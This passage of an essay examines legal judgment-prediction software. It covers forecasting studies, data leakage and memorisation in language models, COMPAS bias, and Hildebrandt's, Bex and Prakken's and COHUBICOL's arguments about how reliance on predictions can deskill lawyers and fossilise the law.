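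The comparison with similar cases was the most useful information. For each filing, the software found the earlier cases with the most similar records and counted how often plaintiffs had won them, much as a litigator does from memory.

Overall, 61% of the forecasts were correct. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, so a lawyer could rely on the confident forecasts and disregard the others. Tort cases, which concern harms such as injuries, were the most predictable, and disputes over business, intellectual property and real estate were among the least. Long cases were hard to predict from the start, and once Lera and colleagues controlled for case length, more documents did not make the forecasts more certain.

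This is outcome forecasting in the full sense, but it forecasts how a lawsuit ends, and lawsuits often end without a judge deciding the merits. Some settle, and the "losses" include cases that courts dismissed on procedural grounds.

A large language model tested in this way may also have been trained on text about the case. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) illustrates this problem with programming puzzles. GPT-4 solved most puzzles from before its training data ended and failed on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised answers. A fair test of a language model therefore needs cases that courts decided after its training.

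Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, came close to this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They used free-speech cases that the European Court of Human Rights published from April 2025 onwards, because models had recited well-known older cases in early trials. GPT-5.4 was right in 77% to 82% of 22 cases across three sets of instructions. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%, so GPT-5.4's best result was one case better.

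The test was still not a forecast, because GPT-5.4 was given the court's own account of the facts and a list of the precedents that the court went on to cite. Its training data ran to the end of August 2025 and may have included some of the judgments. The model might have been expected to do better with these advantages, but 22 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

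Raina and colleagues were more interested in the reasoning, which three senior law students graded against the court's own. When the instructions included a legal expert's description of the steps the court follows, the average grade for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the accuracy of the predictions fell from 82% to 77%. Accuracy therefore can't be used to measure the quality of the reasoning.

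### What better forecasts would answer

Leakage is a fault in how researchers test their models, and they can correct it. They could give a current language model the filings in several thousand pending cases, record its forecasts and compare them with the courts' eventual decisions. If the model did well, Medvedeva and McBride's main criticism would not apply to it.

Such a result would also count against one of Hildebrandt's claims. In her workshop slides, she distinguishes risk, where future cases follow the same distribution as past ones, from uncertainty, where nobody knows the distribution. She classifies judging as a case of uncertainty and calls attempts to model it "unreliable by definition", because people anticipate the consequences of their actions. The study by Lera and colleagues already shows that this is too sweeping. Their model was trained on older lawsuits, and its high-confidence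 predictions of how newer ones would end were nearly always right. Her description better fits the business and intellectual property disputes, whose outcomes were harder to predict from older cases.

More accurate forecasts would not weaken Hildebrandt's argument that even a correct prediction is not a judgment. They would also not explain why a case was predictable. State court cases were easier to forecast than federal ones, and state courts deal largely with small, routine claims, often brought by companies that sue in bulk against people without lawyers. If such defendants nearly always lose, a model can assign a high probability to the next loss, whether the law requires that result or the defendant had a good defence and never raised it.

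## What reliance on predictions does to law, and what Hildebrandt would require

Hildebrandt expects several harms to arise while people still make the decisions but rely on software when making them. For example, a lawyer who learns from software that people without lawyers nearly always lose a certain kind of lawsuit may advise the next such person to settle. A judge with a hundred such cases may give each one less time.

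### Opacity, unfair errors and lost skills

As Stern summarises the 2018 article, opacity has two sources. Makers may withhold their code, for instance to protect a trade secret, so outsiders can't test its reliability. Publishing the code would solve that problem, but most people would still lack the skill to understand the software and, even when experts have checked it, would have to trust whoever made or certified it.

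Hildebrandt also blames the buyers in *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, a Radboud University interview about her project's findings. She says law firms and public bodies buy such products for fear of missing out and spend too little on checking them. The terms of service often put the risk on the buyer.

Building an accurate model can also breach people's rights. Case files contain details of illnesses, debts and family quarrels, which people disclosed so that a court could decide their case. EU data protection law allows organisations to collect personal data only for specified purposes. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, also defends this rule on scientific grounds, arguing that data collected for another purpose are a poor basis for a model. Judgments are an example, because courts write them to justify decisions, and their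 text can therefore reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict, a problem known as leakage.

Her example of discrimination is COMPAS, software that gives American courts a score for the risk that someone will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated black people as high risk more often than white people. The training data recorded more reoffending among black people, and the makers did not design the system to correct for this.

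This can happen without anyone intending it. In an invented example, 60 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in another. In both groups the software flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 75% of the people it flags do reoffend, so it looks equally good for both. But it wrongly flags 16 of the 40 people in the first group who will not reoffend (40%), compared with 8 of the 70 in the second (11%). Deleting race from the data may not help, because other details, such as an address, can stand in for it.

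Hildebrandt also expects what the 2018 article calls "gradual deskilling". As lawyers hand work over to software, the people best placed to check its output become less able to notice when a result is wrong or debatable. A medical case in her 2019 article illustrates the skill they could lose. A model trained on patient data rated people with pneumonia as low risk if they also had asthma. The rating was accurate on the data, probably because hospitals routinely admitted and treated such patients. Doctors saw immediately that using the model to decide whom to admit would be dangerous, because they knew from practice that asthma makes pneumonia worse.

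The deskilling of lawyers is still a forecast. McBride cites a study of legal editors at Thomson Reuters, who used to write summaries of long documents and now mainly correct summaries drafted by software. This change in their work doesn't show whether they have become worse at spotting errors.

### Effect on legal effect

COHUBICOL calls the influence of such tools on human decisions their "effect on legal effect". Software that influences a judge has no authority of its own, but it may help cause the ruling. In her *Introductory Address* to a 2023 conference, Hildebrandt reserves the term "computational law" for systems whose output itself has legal effect, and concludes that these have no future in constitutional democracies. She thinks tools without such effect may still remake the law.

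Diver, McBride and colleagues (2022) give the example of a search engine in *FAQs & methodology*. A lawyer sees the cases that an algorithm ranks as relevant, and may form a different view of the law than if she had assessed all the candidate cases herself. Her argument in court depends on what she found, and the ruling responds to her argument. McBride points to research in which different commercial search systems gave very different results, so the choice of supplier can matter too.

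A prediction can have this effect without anyone reading the case. If a court with a backlog uses predictions to move some cases forward, it also moves others back, though nobody has decided that those should wait. Judges who use COMPAS remain fully responsible for their decisions, but Hildebrandt warns in *Code-Driven Law* that the software's "aura of objectivity" may strongly influence them.

The concept of an "effect on legal effect" is very broad. It covers clerks drafting judgments and textbooks influencing arguments, and Diver and colleagues accept that any legal technology will have some impact, good or bad. Such an effect is therefore not necessarily harmful. Software differs in how many people may rely on the same product. Two clerks will make different mistakes, but Hildebrandt asks what happens if a court uses the same software as the prosecutor. The same error could then affect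 both the prosecutor's case and the court that is supposed to test it.

### How forecasts could hold back the law

Reliance on predictions can also affect the data that later models learn from. Suppose courts have upheld 20 of the last 100 tenants' claims for compensation over noise from building works. A model trained on these cases gives a typical new claim a 20% chance of success.

1. Lawyers who are paid only if they win refuse claims with less than a 30% chance. The number of claims that reach a court falls from 100 a year to 10.
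2. Meanwhile more people work from home, and judges begin to take noise more seriously. They now uphold 40% of the claims they hear, which is 4 of the 10.
3. The makers retrain the model on all the cases. It has now learned from 24 successes in 110 claims, so its estimate rises only to 22%, and lawyers go on refusing.

If lawyers had kept bringing 100 claims a year, the estimate would have reached 30% after one year (60 successes in 200 claims). With 10 claims a year, it takes ten years to reach 30%, and lawyers turn away 900 tenants in that time. If those tenants' claims were as good as the ones that went ahead, 360 of them would have won.

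Judges often change their minds because a lawyer makes an argument that no court has accepted before, whereas in the example they do so without help. A model can't learn from past decisions that such an argument might work, because it has never succeeded. This is what Hildebrandt means in the Radboud University interview when she warns of "fossilising the law". She says that systems learn to repeat the past, while judges have to adapt the law to new circumstances without betraying the expectations that earlier decisions raised.

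The loop could be weaker than this. If lawyers brought the ten best claims instead of a typical ten, courts would uphold more of them and the estimate would rise faster. It would also rise faster if the makers gave recent cases more weight. Lawyers have always refused claims they expected to lose, but they disagree with one another, so a client turned away by one lawyer may find another. That becomes less likely if they all consult the same model. So far the loop has had little chance to operate through commercial products. In 2023 McBride found very few that offered judgment prediction, and two of them, Case Crunch and CourtQuant, had already closed.

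Language models weaken Hildebrandt's claim that such systems lag behind "by definition". A lawyer can give a model yesterday's ruling along with a question, and the model can use the ruling without retraining. Like a lawyer, it still interprets the ruling in ways it learned from older texts.

In the interview, Hildebrandt's concern about these models is mostly practical. She mentions tools that write arguments for a lawyer's plea and a Dutch judge who used ChatGPT to determine damages, and calls this "a risky business". But she thinks ChatGPT has given lawyers a wake-up call. A debate that used to be abstract or very technical now concerns questions such as who is liable when an automated decision is wrong, and whether companies should make money from access to the law.

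### Courts that want consistency

Some courts are interested in software because it repeats past decisions. McBride reports that judges at the French appeal courts in Douai and Rennes tested AI software designed to make rulings vary less for three months. Shanghai's "206 System" for criminal cases can alert users when a draft judgment departs from the approach in earlier, similar cases. Its other claimed functions include summarising evidence, identifying gaps in it and drafting the judgment. Yadong Cui, a former president of Shanghai's senior court, describes the dream of making justice "a real science".

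McBride does not say whether rulings became more alike in either place, so these examples are evidence of what courts want, not of what the software achieved. The aim is reasonable, since a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. But an alert that appears only when a judge departs from earlier cases makes conforming easier than departing, even when the earlier cases were wrong.

Hildebrandt thinks some support for such tools rests on a mistake about the rule of law. In the *Introductory Address* she argues that a gap between a rule and its execution serves the rule of law, because it leaves room for an independent court to interpret the rule. People may see any such gap as a defect if they take the rule of law to mean that officials carry out every rule without exception.

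### Fewer errors or justice in each case

In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken (2021) doubt that predictions could make judges more consistent in a way that the law should welcome. Suppose 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If all you know about a man is that his name is Giovanni, you can reasonably say there is an 80% chance that he is Italian. Once you learn that his surname is Dutch, that figure no longer applies to him. Similarly, judges always know more about a case than its predicted outcome, so even if a model is right about 80% of cases, it doesn't follow that there is an 80% chance that a rational judge would decide this one as predicted.

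If all judges followed the model, their rulings would agree and the model would become 100% accurate, but old mistakes in the training data would tend to become the law. Judges who only consulted the model might still feel pressure to accept its answer and might think less hard about the case.

Bex and Prakken allow that following predictions could be rational if research showed that judges who always did so made fewer mistakes overall. Banks reason this way about loans. To limit their losses across thousands of customers, they accept that they will treat some reliable ones unfairly. Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to courts adopting a similar aim. But this would change the purpose of judging, since most legal procedures are meant to achieve justice in the individual case and would probably not allow a judge to ignore the details of that case.

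These aims are closer than they seem in the comparison with a bank, because a wrong ruling is also an injustice to somebody. A defendant choosing in advance between a judge who is wrong in 10% of cases and a program that is wrong in 5% might sensibly pick the program.

Hildebrandt's work suggests the reply that these percentages depend on someone deciding which rulings were errors. She notes in her 2019 article that the "ground truth" used to test a model is often contested. This reply is good where the law is unclear, but weak for mistakes that any lawyer would recognise, such as a miscalculated deadline. Unlike Bex and Prakken, she would not leave the choice to legal policy, because she also believes that law is "fundamentally incomputable".

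Bex and Prakken agree with Hildebrandt that reasons matter. They argue that a prediction can help a judge only through an explanation in legal terms. The judge should assess that explanation on its merits, as with a law journal article, and ignore the fact that a model predicted the outcome. In 2021 they thought that models working from raw text could not supply such explanations. Language models now can, which makes the experiments they called for more urgent. Those experiments would test whether judges make better decisions when they receive the explanations.

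### Challenging how a model is built

Hildebrandt's main remedy is agonistic machine learning. The name comes from a strand of democratic theory that treats continuing disagreement as productive. Companies and governments that base decisions on a model would have to explore other ways of modelling the same people or events. *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* proposes that developers, lawyers and the people subject to a system's decisions should have a duty to question its design. They could dispute what the model predicts, which data it learns from and how its makers measure success.

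A tenants' association could use this to challenge the noise model. A model that always predicts the most common outcome can still have high accuracy, so the association could demand that the makers also report how many good claims the model would lead lawyers to refuse. It could also ask for a rival version that gives recent cases more weight, while landlords might want one that includes settlements. If one version gave a claim a 20% chance and another gave it 35%, lawyers would learn that the figure depends on the makers' choices and that a rigid 30% cut-off is a bad rule.

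Hildebrandt also endorses a proposal by Hofman, Sharma and Watts that anyone who claims to have confirmed a prediction should first have publicly registered the study design, including the data preparation and the measures of success. This would make it harder to try several measures and publish only the one that gives the best result.

Her proposal is less clear about who settles a dispute. In court an argument ends with a ruling, but an argument about two rival models could go on indefinitely. Hildebrandt relies largely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to challenge automated decisions and lets non-profit organisations act for them. But the relevant article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. EU data protection authorities still count a decision as automated if a person rubber-stamps the output. A lawyer who weighs a forecast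 against other considerations before turning a tenant away has made a human decision, which the article probably doesn't cover.

### Building in the means to object

Legal protection by design would build into a system the means to contest its output and hold someone to account. It differs from automatic compliance, where software only enforces a rule. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt objects that such software enacts, interprets and applies the rule in a single step, with no room for argument in between.

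A tool like Shanghai's could follow either approach. If its makers wanted automatic compliance, they could have it reject any draft judgment that departed from earlier cases. If they wanted legal protection, they could have it show the earlier cases to both parties, who could then argue about whether the cases were similar. They could also have it require the judge to record a provisional view before seeing the alert. McBride recommends features like this that prompt reflection, which researchers call "cognitive forcing functions".

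Such features take time, and courts and law firms usually buy software to save time. Hildebrandt writes in the *Introductory Address* that automation will probably reduce the chance to contest decisions if that chance makes automation less efficient. Software makers are therefore unlikely to offer much protection unless the law requires it.

The EU's AI Act does so in part. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Makers of high-risk systems must document them and design them for human oversight, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). This category covers tools for courts but not for law firms, so the noise model would fall outside it.

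### Lawyers who can check what makers claim

These remedies all depend on people who can tell a sound model from a bad one. Hildebrandt wants legal education to prepare lawyers for this, and says in the Radboud interview that their training already teaches them to ask the right questions and foresee counterarguments. They would not have to become programmers. A lawyer needs no mathematics to ask whether the text used in a test existed before the court decided the case, and most of the studies that claim to predict judgments fail on this point alone. But the lawyer can only get an answer if the makers disclose what they did.

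COHUBICOL's Typology of Legal Technologies is meant to teach lawyers to ask such questions. Lawyers and computer scientists spent about nine months working together on a selection of 30 applications, research papers and datasets. For each one, they compared the makers' claims with the published evidence and considered how it might change legal effect. One entry, *JURI SAYS*, covers Medvedeva's forecasting website.

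| What the makers claim | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| It predicts future decisions. | It uses documents from before the judgment, but the website publishes each prediction only after the court has decided. |
| It learns from its mistakes every month. | More data may improve a model but do not guarantee it, and the accuracy fluctuates widely. |
| It highlights the sentences most strongly related to the judgment. | The method is unclear, and it is hard to find patterns in the highlights. |

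The reviewers also note that the model can learn only from past cases, a limitation they call "status quo bias". They warn that lawyers who rely on such predictions may plan their cases around something other than the legal merits. The system's makers oppose using it to decide cases.

The entry is quite critical, even though Medvedeva also co-wrote the Typology. The reviewers could go into detail because the makers had published so much about their methods. Commercial products are harder to check this way. The reviewers worked from public information, so if a company kept its tests secret, they could say little more than that its claims lacked support. They also did not plan to keep the entries up to date, and the main research for this one dates from October 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A lawyer choosing a product today would have to ask its maker the same questions again.
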